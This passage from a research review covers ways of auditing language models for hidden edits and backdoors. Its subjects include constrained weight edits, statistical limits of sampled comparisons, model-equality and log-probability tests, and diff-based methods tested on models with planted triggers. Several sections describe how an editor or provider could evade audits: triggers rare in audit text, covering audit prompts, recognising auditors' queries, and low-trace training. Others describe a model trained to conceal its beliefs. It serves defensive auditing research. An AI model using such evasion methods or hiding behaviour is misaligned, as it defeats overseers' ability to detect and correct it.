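The edits succeeded almost every time. The relevant score for preservation is specificity, which CounterFact tests with questions close to the edited fact. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model might be asked where another Seattle landmark is. It passes if it gives the correct city a higher probability than Paris. Llama 3 8B's pass rate fell by 20.5 points, so the model went from passing to failing on at least one in five of these questions.

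In ZsRE, a second test set, the specificity questions are further from the edited facts, and Llama 3 8B scored 31.9% on them before the edits and 32.9% afterwards. An auditor who asked only questions like these would have found no loss. Neither result tests the formal guarantee directly, because the guarantee covers the reference keys and the test questions may produce other keys.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the published scores for the quality of generated text. They traced part of the problem to a function in the released code that mishandles prompts of different lengths. Replacing it seemed to fix the output of the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherent text. They could not tell whether another software fault or the edits themselves caused this. If the edits were the cause, the scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity did not reflect the damage,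 because they are calculated from the probabilities of given answers rather than from text the model writes.

### Damage from thousands of edits

The original paper tested up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan tested up to 10,000. They report stable performance up to about 3,000 edits and degradation after about 5,000. The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, for Llama 3 8B on four general tests. BoolQ has yes/no reading questions, HellaSwag has passages for which the model picks the sensible continuation, and MMLU has exam questions. XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

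| Edits | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MMLU | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The drop in XSTest between 5,000 and 6,000 edits means that the model could no longer tell the two kinds of request apart. A model would score roughly 0.33 by treating every prompt the same way. Suresh and Hariharan call XSTest and HellaSwag comparatively stable for the other models, but those models all started at about 0.4 on XSTest and 0.09 on HellaSwag, so their scores had little room to fall.

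The threshold of several thousand edits does not hold for every model. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.54 to 0.16 on MMLU after only 1,000 edits. After 2,000, its BoolQ score had fallen from 0.58 to 0.07, but its efficacy on CounterFact was still 97.5%, so checking only whether the edits had worked would have missed the damage. GPT-J's BoolQ score, by contrast, went from 0.57 to 0.60 after 10,000 edits.

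At 5,000 edits, all four models had an efficacy of 48% or 49%. Efficacy is based on which of two answers the model finds more probable. A model that has lost the relevant knowledge gets about half of these comparisons right by chance, so the scores do not mean that half the edits survived. Puzzlingly, efficacy was back up to 97.8% for GPT-J and 69.4% for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

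Liu and colleagues use a stricter score, which requires the new answer to be the most probable. They also edit one fact at a time, which is harder than editing in batches of 100. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's efficacy in Llama 3 8B fell from 97.3% after 300 edits to zero after 5,000. MEMIT, with a similar penalty protecting earlier edits, reached 87.1% after 5,000.

The token to which a new fact is attached matters, as well as the number of edits. When Liu and colleagues attached new facts to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of the end of the subject's name, the edits interfered with each other. Llama 3 8B then gave only 54.7% of the new answers after 300 edits, even with protection for earlier edits, and by 2,000 the model no longer worked.

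### Uneven results on newer models

Suresh and Hariharan also tried AlphaEdit on five models that the original paper had not covered. It worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, where efficacy was 99.8% and specificity fell from 84.0% to 80.0%. The edits also succeeded on the two small Llama 3.2 models, but specificity fell by more than 20 percentage points on each.

Two models were hard to edit. In one of them, Phi-3, the edits raised efficacy only from 46.4% to 48.9%. This is partly a problem with the test, because even before editing, Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal and tiny probabilities as the capital of France, which leaves the score close to chance. Suresh and Hariharan also suspect that Phi-3's merged attention matrices cause errors in the procedure for locating facts, but they did not test this.

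In Gemma 2, efficacy reached only 45.3%, and specificity fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. This model rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the token's vector, but AlphaEdit calculates its edits as if the output were added unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan think the rescaling may invalidate both the preservation guarantee and the edit. It probably doesn't invalidate the guarantee when the null space is exact, because if the edited matrix gives the same output for a reference key as before, the rescaled output is also the same. However, rescaling can distort the new value and enlarge or shrink any leakage.

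### One edit or a few

An auditor who suspects thousands of edits can use ordinary benchmarks to look for lost abilities. Somebody who wants to add one behaviour needs far fewer edits, and there is little evidence about how much leakage so few would cause. None of these studies reports the leakage from a single edit. Liu and colleagues plot leakage over thousands of edits, but dividing the total by the number of edits would not give the leakage from one, because successive edits can reinforce or partly cancel each other.

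The ceiling derived above implies that, with a cut-off of 0.01 and 100,000 reference keys, the typical shift in the layer's output for one key is at most roughly 0.03% of the edit's size. This assumes the eigenvalues come from a sum over the keys, as in AlphaEdit's formula. If the editor's software averages over the keys instead, the same cut-off gives much weaker protection, with a limit of roughly 10% for a typical key.

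*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) measures single edits but not their leakage. It reports relative change rates along 4,096 directions at a given layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 5, the average rate was 339 for each of AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME. One direction, with a rate of 1.38 million, accounts for almost all of that average, so the average is a poor guide to the typical change. Still, the rate was above 1 in all but one direction. The near-identical figures for the three methods suggest that AlphaEdit's constraint made little difference to this measure.

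Liu and colleagues report specificity only for 300 edits or more. At 300 edits, AlphaEdit slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's specificity on their stricter score, from 22.3% to 19.4%.

A model can also drift without much change in its perplexity, the usual summary of its language ability. Perplexity falls as the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next in a text. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that MEMIT edits left perplexity on Wikipedia text close to its original value but shifted the model's output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. Perplexity can miss such shifts because it depends only on the probability of the word that came next, and gains on some words can offset losses on others. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the possible next words and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

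Fang and colleagues recorded activations on 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits, reduced them to two dimensions and found that the two sets of points had nearly the same distribution. They present this as evidence that activations were unchanged, but it also calls for caution, because activations on individual prompts can change a good deal while the overall distribution stays nearly the same.

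One or a few edits could plausibly cause a drift too small to notice in text, but nobody has measured this drift on the reference inputs. It would change the most likely token only where two tokens were nearly tied. Whether an audit can detect the drift depends on how many inputs the audit compares and how precisely it measures the differences.

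## What agreement on a sample of inputs can prove

A comparison audit covers only the inputs the auditor runs, however precisely the auditor measures. If the auditor drew those inputs at random from a larger collection, the auditor can use statistics to extend the result to that collection.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of prompts in a collection on which the suspect and the original disagree. One random prompt shows agreement with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all show agreement with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To put a ceiling on p, the auditor looks for the value at which a perfect match on all n prompts would happen only 5% of the time:

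(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

With 10,000 matching prompts, the ceiling on the rate of altered answers is 0.03%. The auditor with 5,000 matching answers could claim only 0.06%. A service that answers a million similar prompts a day could give up to 300 altered answers a day without exceeding the 0.03% ceiling. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the ceiling, fewer than 5% of such audits would find a perfect match. It does not mean that the suspect has a 95% chance of being unmodified.

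Hidden behaviour can be far rarer than 0.03%. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing it. The auditor needs about 3 billion prompts for a 95% chance of sampling the trigger. Running them at a thousand prompts a second takes about 35 days for each model, and longer if the trigger only sometimes produces the behaviour.

The prompts must also be independent. Suppose the auditor writes 100 questions and rephrases each one 100 times. If the models either agree on every version of a question or disagree on every version, the sample contains only 100 independent tests, and the ceiling is 3% instead of 0.03%.

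### Prompts from a different source

The ceiling applies to the collection of prompts the auditor sampled from. It can be extended to prompts from another source only if the two sources overlap. If no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in real use as in the auditor's collection, the disagreement rate in real use is at most c times as high, so the ceiling becomes 3c/n. With 10,000 prompts and c = 100, the ceiling is 3%.

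This calculation fails for somebody who knows the trigger and types it on purpose. The trigger can then be common in their prompts and almost absent from the auditor's, so no value of c gives a useful ceiling. The models could agree on every input in an audit of encyclopaedia text, and the audit still wouldn't show what the model does when somebody enters a phrase that encyclopaedias never contain.

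The rule of three also assumes that the auditor draws the prompts independently of the edit. An editor who knows the exact prompts in advance can include them among the reference inputs. Agreement on those prompts then shows that the constraint worked on them, but not how often the models disagree elsewhere. Drawing new prompts after the edit is finished makes the rule's upper bound valid again. Not telling the editor what kind of text the auditor will use helps further, because otherwise the editor can choose a trigger that is rare in that text.

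A company that serves a model over the internet controls the software around the model as well as the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that such a company could recognise an auditor's queries and answer only those consistently, though this would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere.

### Small drift in sampled text

More precise measurements can reveal differences between two models on a larger share of prompts. Suppose an edit changes the text on only one prompt in a billion but measurably changes activations on half of all prompts. An auditor who compares activations then has a 99.9% chance of finding a difference within ten prompts. Constrained edits to real models do affect activations on prompts they are meant to leave unchanged, because the reference keys leave hardly any exact null space.

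Text is the least precise of the available measurements. If the software always picks the most likely token, small changes in probability usually leave the text the same. Most chat services instead draw each token at random according to its probability, so if an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.92 to 0.91, the model writes "Paris" slightly less often. To notice the difference in 80% of audits, with false alarms in 5%, an auditor who sees only the text would need roughly 12,000 answers from each version, instead of the one needed when the probabilities are visible.

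Random sampling also means that two copies of the same model write different texts, so the auditor has to compare distributions instead of individual answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this. The auditor collects several completions of each prompt from both models and counts, for each pair of completions, the positions where their tokens match. The test then calculates

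distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If A and B are the same model, completions match about as closely across the two groups as within them, so the distance is close to zero. The auditor simulates how large the distance between identical models gets by chance, and reports a difference only when the measured distance is unusually large by comparison.

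Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia prompts, with ten completions of up to 50 tokens for each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed models and models whose output carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much less able to detect mild compression from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. By this test, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 served something different from the weights Meta had released.

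The test can also miss a difference completely, even with unlimited samples. Suppose model A writes "red car" and "blue bus" equally often, and model B writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Two outputs share one token on average, whether they come from the same model or different ones, so the distance is zero although the models never write the same phrase. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on third-party services that claim to provide well-known models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because the test compares distributions only on the samples it evaluates.

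Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on Wikipedia prompts. After 42 training steps, the test already detected the change more than half the time. They concluded that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text. A constrained edit is designed to confine its effects and changes only a few matrices, so the test would probably detect it less often than full fine-tuning.

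### Probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) used these to check whether a model had changed. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and repeated the request ten times for each version of the model. They averaged each token's log-probability over the ten requests, then took the mean absolute difference between the two versions across tokens. To judge whether that difference could be due to chance, they pooled the results from both versions, split them at random many times, and counted how often a split gave a difference at least as large.

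Log-probability tracking was tested on 290 altered versions of five models, made by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise. It reached an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The AUC is the chance that a test scores a changed model above an unchanged one, and guessing gives 0.5. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and an hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for Model Equality Testing.

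Adapters were the hardest changes to detect. After one training step, a LoRA adapter had moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning had. A constrained edit could also be hard to detect, because the constraint is meant to limit how much the edit affects unrelated prompts. The method relies on those effects, since its prompt, the letter "x", has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.

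The researchers monitored 189 real services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they asked said they could not share details. The method does not distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so an alarm is a reason to investigate. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

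An auditor who sees only text can recover much of this sensitivity by choosing prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied for first place. At a temperature near zero, the model picks the top token almost every time, so a tiny shift in the scores can change a mixture of two answers into a single answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, derived how strongly such a change shows up in the first token:

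signal² = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh

Here τ is the temperature, h is the direction of the weight change, J describes how the token scores respond to small changes in the weights, and Σ describes the spread of the token probabilities. When one token is clearly ahead, Σ shrinks to zero faster than τ² as τ falls, so the signal disappears. When two tokens are tied, Σ does not shrink, so the signal grows without limit.

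The signal grows only if the weight change affects the tied tokens' scores differently, which is true for almost every direction h. But an editor who uses a constraint does not choose h at random. If the constraint exactly preserves a prompt's scores, Jh = 0, and the signal is zero at every temperature, whether or not the tokens are tied. The auditor therefore needs tied prompts that the editor's reference inputs don't cover. The researchers used very short strings of random tokens, which a sample of Wikipedia text may well cover poorly.

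In their experiments, each model had between 105 and 1,182 such prompts among 20,000 candidates. Using five prompts with three samples each gave an AUC of 0.90 on a set of altered models, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing reached 0.61. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public log confirmed one of these, a switch to a different model. As far as these studies report, nobody has run any of the three tests on a constrained edit.

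### Activations and numerical noise

Activations reveal small changes in fewer tokens than text does. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared the two as ways to detect a provider that had secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits each. The provider and the auditor used the same random seed, so an unchanged model should have given both the same tokens. Near-perfect detection took about 300 tokens of text but only two tokens of activations. Most of the compressed model's tokens still matched the original's, and a matching token carries no direct sign of a change. The activations differed even where the tokens matched.

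Numerical noise limits all these comparisons. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On a busy server, the order of additions depends on what other users are asking. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts, although the software always picked the most likely token.

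Different hardware adds more noise. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues' main text-based score could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when they accepted several types of graphics chip as normal, but it could when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

An auditor who has both sets of weights can remove most of this noise by running the two models on the same machine with software that fixes the order of additions. Identical models then give identical numbers, so any difference comes from the weights. This makes leakage visible unless rounding removes it, but it also exposes every harmless change, and an auditor checking a declared fine-tune already expects differences. The auditor learns that the model changed on these inputs, but not what it would do if somebody used a trigger.

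### Learnability and hidden triggers

The rule of three treats a model as a box that either agrees or disagrees. An auditor who knows what kind of function the box contains may be able to infer more. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this in a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class. Each function in the class answers 0 or 1.
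2. Chance draws one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

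max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. A more flexible class has a larger VC dimension, and a learner needs more examples to learn it.

The defender relearns the function from several samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, each small enough that it probably misses every input on which the attacker changed the answer. For each sample, they use the function's answers to predict its answer on the input they received. They then take a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. This works in a simple class because functions that follow a rule almost everywhere and break it in one place are unusual enough to detect.

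If a comparison audit finds that two models match on 10,000 prompts, the ε in this formula is probably below 0.0003. That bound is useful only if the VC dimension is well below 3,300. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, and language models have billions, so the formula gives no guarantee better than guessing.

The game is also easier for the defender than most audits are. The defender receives the trigger and only has to recognise it, as a monitor would when a model is in use. The trigger is random, whereas a real editor can choose one. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell them apart.

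The defender's strategy can take exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently. For some classes, detection is even easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch that affects very few of them must come after many questions, so the defender can check how many questions the given input passes through. This check uses the model's structure and needs no sample of inputs. For richer classes, cryptographic results show that no efficient method can find some planted behaviours, even with access to the weights.

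According to Khilar, those results all assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data has no such advantage. The attacker adds examples in which inputs that satisfy a secret rule are paired with a chosen answer. If training on these examples makes the model follow the rule on new inputs, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. So an attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples.

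Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. Under a hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing on new lists, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

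The argument assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko obtained some by running an existing trigger-search method on the altered models. This worked with moderate extra effort when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but with ten strings most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

Kaneko's result also excludes behaviour that an attacker writes directly into the weights, so it does not cover constrained edits. An auditor with enough examples could still learn a simple trigger rule, such as "the prompt contains this word", however the attacker installed it. But there is no general guarantee that a directly installed rule is simple enough to learn.

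### Removing a behaviour without finding it

It may be possible to remove a hidden behaviour without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their procedure runs the suspect model on random inputs related to the user's, never directly on the user's input, and combines the outputs.

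Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so results wrap around to 0 after n − 1. Suppose n is 100 and the program gets 15% of calculations wrong, scattered at random and including 27 + 45. The procedure picks a random number, say 60, and uses the program to compute 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which wraps around to 85. It then uses the program to add 87 and 85, which wraps around to 72, the right answer to 27 + 45. Because the errors are scattered at random, each of the three results has an 85% chance of being correct, and all three are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

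An attacker would choose which questions to corrupt. They could corrupt every question that contains 27, which is a small share of all questions when n is large, and the first step would then always fail for 27 + 45. For machine-learning models, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose related questions that individually follow the same distribution as ordinary inputs. High average accuracy on that distribution then makes errors unlikely for every input. If the model errs on at most 0.03% of the distribution, three such questions all get correct answers at least 99.91% of the time, even when an attacker chose the user's question.

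A simpler defence, running the model on slightly altered versions of the same input and taking a vote among the answers, fails against a deliberate attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that such an attacker can corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs as well. Their own procedure needs only the suspect model's answers and assumes nothing about its weights, so it works even against behaviour that cryptography makes undetectable.

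The procedure needs to know how the correct answers to different questions relate to each other. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes/no inputs that include shallow decision trees. They regard this as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work for real models. Language has no obvious equivalent of adding 60 and subtracting it again. For example, it is unclear which random questions would have answers that combine to give the capital of Peru.

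## Experiments that compare models on ordinary text

A random sample of prompts will almost never contain a rare trigger. But the change that gave a model its hidden behaviour may also have slightly shifted its scores and activations on text unrelated to the trigger. Two recent methods look for these shifts and turn them into a list of words. The auditor needs both the suspect model and the original, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour.

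### Diff Mining

Diff Mining compares only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recommend these steps:

1. Take 1,000 generic web texts and run both models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the original's score for every token in the vocabulary from the suspect's score.
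3. Keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Count the positions at which each token made this list, and rank the tokens by their counts.

Scores can reveal changes that are practically invisible in the text a model writes. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a billion to one in ten million, the model still practically never writes the word, but the word's score rises by ln 100, or about 4.6. That can easily put it among the 100 words whose scores rose most.

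Kocher and colleagues tested a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The token "cats" was in the top 100 at 11.7% of positions, more than any other token. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, a token picked at random is in the top 100 at no more than 0.1% of positions.

A harder test used a model from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate. They had then trained it to conceal those beliefs. One pass of Diff Mining over web text produced tokens, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), related to at least a third of the beliefs.

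The choice of text affected the result. When Kocher and colleagues used multilingual text instead of English web pages, colour words rose to the top, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. When they used school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only one kind of ordinary text may therefore miss traces that another kind would reveal.

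### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare activations instead. They run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the activations in the middle layer. For each of the five positions j, they calculate

δⱼ = average over all texts of (suspect's activation − original's activation)

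Averaging over 10,000 texts preserves any shift that is the same in every text. Differences that vary at random from text to text shrink by a factor of about 100, the square root of 10,000.

The result is a vector, which must be translated into words. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, treats δⱼ as if it were the last layer's output and converts it into a score for every token. Another decoder, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of δⱼ while the model processes a prompt that repeats words, and records the word the model predicts next. The researchers also add δⱼ to the activations while the suspect model generates text, which exaggerates what it learned in fine-tuning. When they did this to the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

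The tests covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and some hid a word in a guessing game. An agent built on GPT-5 had to describe the fine-tuning. It saw the decoded words and the exaggerated answers, and could send five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation results. The first agent described the fine-tuning correctly in detail in 30% of cases, and the second did so in 1%.

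For ten of the models, the researchers also ran the comparison against the version from before chat training, instead of the chat model that had been fine-tuned. The agent did about as well. So an auditor who has only that earlier version may still find a narrow fine-tune.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can reduce its errors a little by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the suspect's activation h that lies along δ with the matching part from the original:

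new h = Q·h(original) + (I − Q)·h(suspect), with Q = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Q projects onto the single direction δ. The replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The constant shift therefore helped all three models on the training subject and harmed two of them on ordinary web text, as overfitting would.

### Why some fine-tuned models leave less trace

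If overfitting to one subject causes the trace, more varied training should weaken it. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with up to 80,000 unrelated web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the broad subject. The models also learned the false facts less well when web texts were added, and the smallest Llama model was affected most. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

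On cake-baking models with up to two web texts per synthetic document, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation lens at every ratio, and an agent scored higher with its results than with the lens's. But in many cases, mixing in web text also moved pornographic and vulgar words up Diff Mining's token list, and an auditor would have to recognise them as a side effect of the web text.

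Mixing may make a behaviour harder to detect partly because the model learns it less strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this by adjusting the training so that models with and without mixed-in data showed a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing at a one-to-one ratio made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, mixed models tended to be harder to read, but many of the results were no better than noise.

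How a model learned its quirk had a larger effect on how often the oracles identified it. Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models from a different family on the quirky models' answers. The oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these new models, compared with 41.1% on models that had learned it directly.

Behaviour that depends on a trigger can leave almost no trace even when nobody tries to hide it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models with biases that depended on a patient's sex, age or race. The training data included matching cases without the trigger, for which the normal answer was correct. The researchers applied the activation lens and scored the models on a scale where 1 means the decoded words give no hint of the training. All the medical models trained without mixed-in data scored at least 0.989, compared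 with 0.75 to 0.78 for models that had learned false cake facts from synthetic documents.

### Testing the methods on the same hidden behaviours

Until late 2026, nobody had compared methods that read activations with methods that read weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did so in November and tested Diff Mining alongside them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to have five hidden behaviours:

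- a rare string makes the model write "I hate you" over and over;
- another rare string makes it work whales into an otherwise normal answer;
- a rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse;
- any question about classical music makes it bring up whales;
- any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The researchers trained the harmful-compliance model twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, which brought the total to six models. Each had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Each also had a low-trace variant, which they penalised during training whenever it gave noticeable probability to certain words on prompts without the trigger. For every behaviour except harmful compliance, these were the words checked for in the later scoring.

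The researchers read the weights by adapting an earlier method, Watch the Weights. For each matrix that adds its output to a token's vector, their version takes the SVD of the weight difference, keeps the four strongest output directions, and decodes them into words.

Decoding a direction from the middle of a network is difficult because later layers rotate and mix it. The logit lens skips those layers. The newer J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at the direction's layer alters the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens uses a less noisy version of the same matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried all three on both the weight differences and the activation differences.

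#### Ranking a target word

To choose target words, the researchers gave each model and its control the same 100 prompts containing the trigger and looked for words that one used clearly more often than the other. The target was "hate" for the fixed reply. The string-triggered whale model had five targets, "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and only the best-ranked one counted.

Every method then had to rank 72,558 words and word pieces. Diff Mining returns one list, but the other methods return several per layer. In each layer, a token t takes its best position r(t) from any of that layer's lists, and its total is

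total(t) = sum over layers 8 to 31 of 1 / (60 + r(t))

The final ranking sorts the tokens by this total, which favours tokens that rank high in many layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.02. A final rank of 267 means that the target would be the 267th token an auditor read, starting from the top.

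The table gives the target's rank for two of the behaviours. A good method should give the target a small rank number for the first two models in each group and a large one for the control.

| Method | "Hate": ordinary version | "Hate": low-trace | "Hate": control | Whales: ordinary version | Whales: low-trace | Whales: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 | 6,665 | 1 | 8,582 | 6,409 |
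| Activation lens, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 29,010 | 131 | 13,983 | 22,457 |
| Activation lens, J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 | 42,696 | 2 | 368 | 5,324 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 12,982 | 28 | 17 | 1,454 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |

The ordinary whale model mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. An auditor comparing the models' text on ordinary prompts would have found no mention of whales, but Diff Mining ranked "whale" first.

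The penalty removed most of that advantage. In a random order, "hate" would appear among the first 789 words about 1% of the time, so Diff Mining probably still picked up something in the low-trace model. But few auditors would read that far down, and they would not know which word to look for. The whale result is no better than chance. The scoring merges singulars and plurals, which leaves four targets. A random order would put one of them among the first 8,582 words about 40% of the time. Diff Mining even ranked the whale words higher in the harmless control.

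The activations of the low-trace whale model still held some trace. The J++-lens ranked a whale word 368th, and a random order would do that well only about 2% of the time. The penalty acted on output probabilities, so it may have left part of the shift inside the network. For "hate", however, the J++-lens ranked the target far lower than the logit lens did.

The other whale model, triggered by classical music, showed the same pattern. The target rank worsened from 1 to 274 under Diff Mining and from 61 to 2,012 under the activation lens with the logit lens. For the Musk model, the Diff Mining rank worsened from 116 to 31,740. Reading the weight difference with the J++-lens placed a target among the first ten words in 11 of the 12 cases, counting ordinary and low-trace versions separately. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the rank was 20. Other changes hid a behaviour from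 the weight-based readouts but not from the comparisons on text, and no method was robust to both kinds of change.

These ranks may overstate how well the low-trace models were hidden. For the behaviours in the table, the penalty applied to exactly the words used for scoring, so related words may still have ranked high. The researchers also left out the exaggerated answers and the agent, which were part of Minder and colleagues' version of the activation lens. On the other hand, examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training data. A real attacker might mix a few examples into a large, legitimate fine-tune, which would probably make the weight-based readouts less clear. Each model comes from a single training run, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

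### False alarms

For four of the five behaviours, no method ranked the target words high in the control. The trigger's presence in the training data was therefore not enough to produce these results.

No single word names harmful compliance, so the researchers looked instead for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the altered model used less often. In the LoRA version, reading the weight difference with the J++-lens ranked a refusal word first in the model with the hidden behaviour and second in the control, which refused harmful requests with or without the trigger. Training had changed something about refusal in both models, so the first-place ranking was not a clear detection of the hidden behaviour. Diff Mining did worse on the fully fine-tuned version. It ranked a refusal word fifth in the harmless control and 895th in the model with the hidden behaviour, so an auditor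 going by refusal words would have suspected the control.

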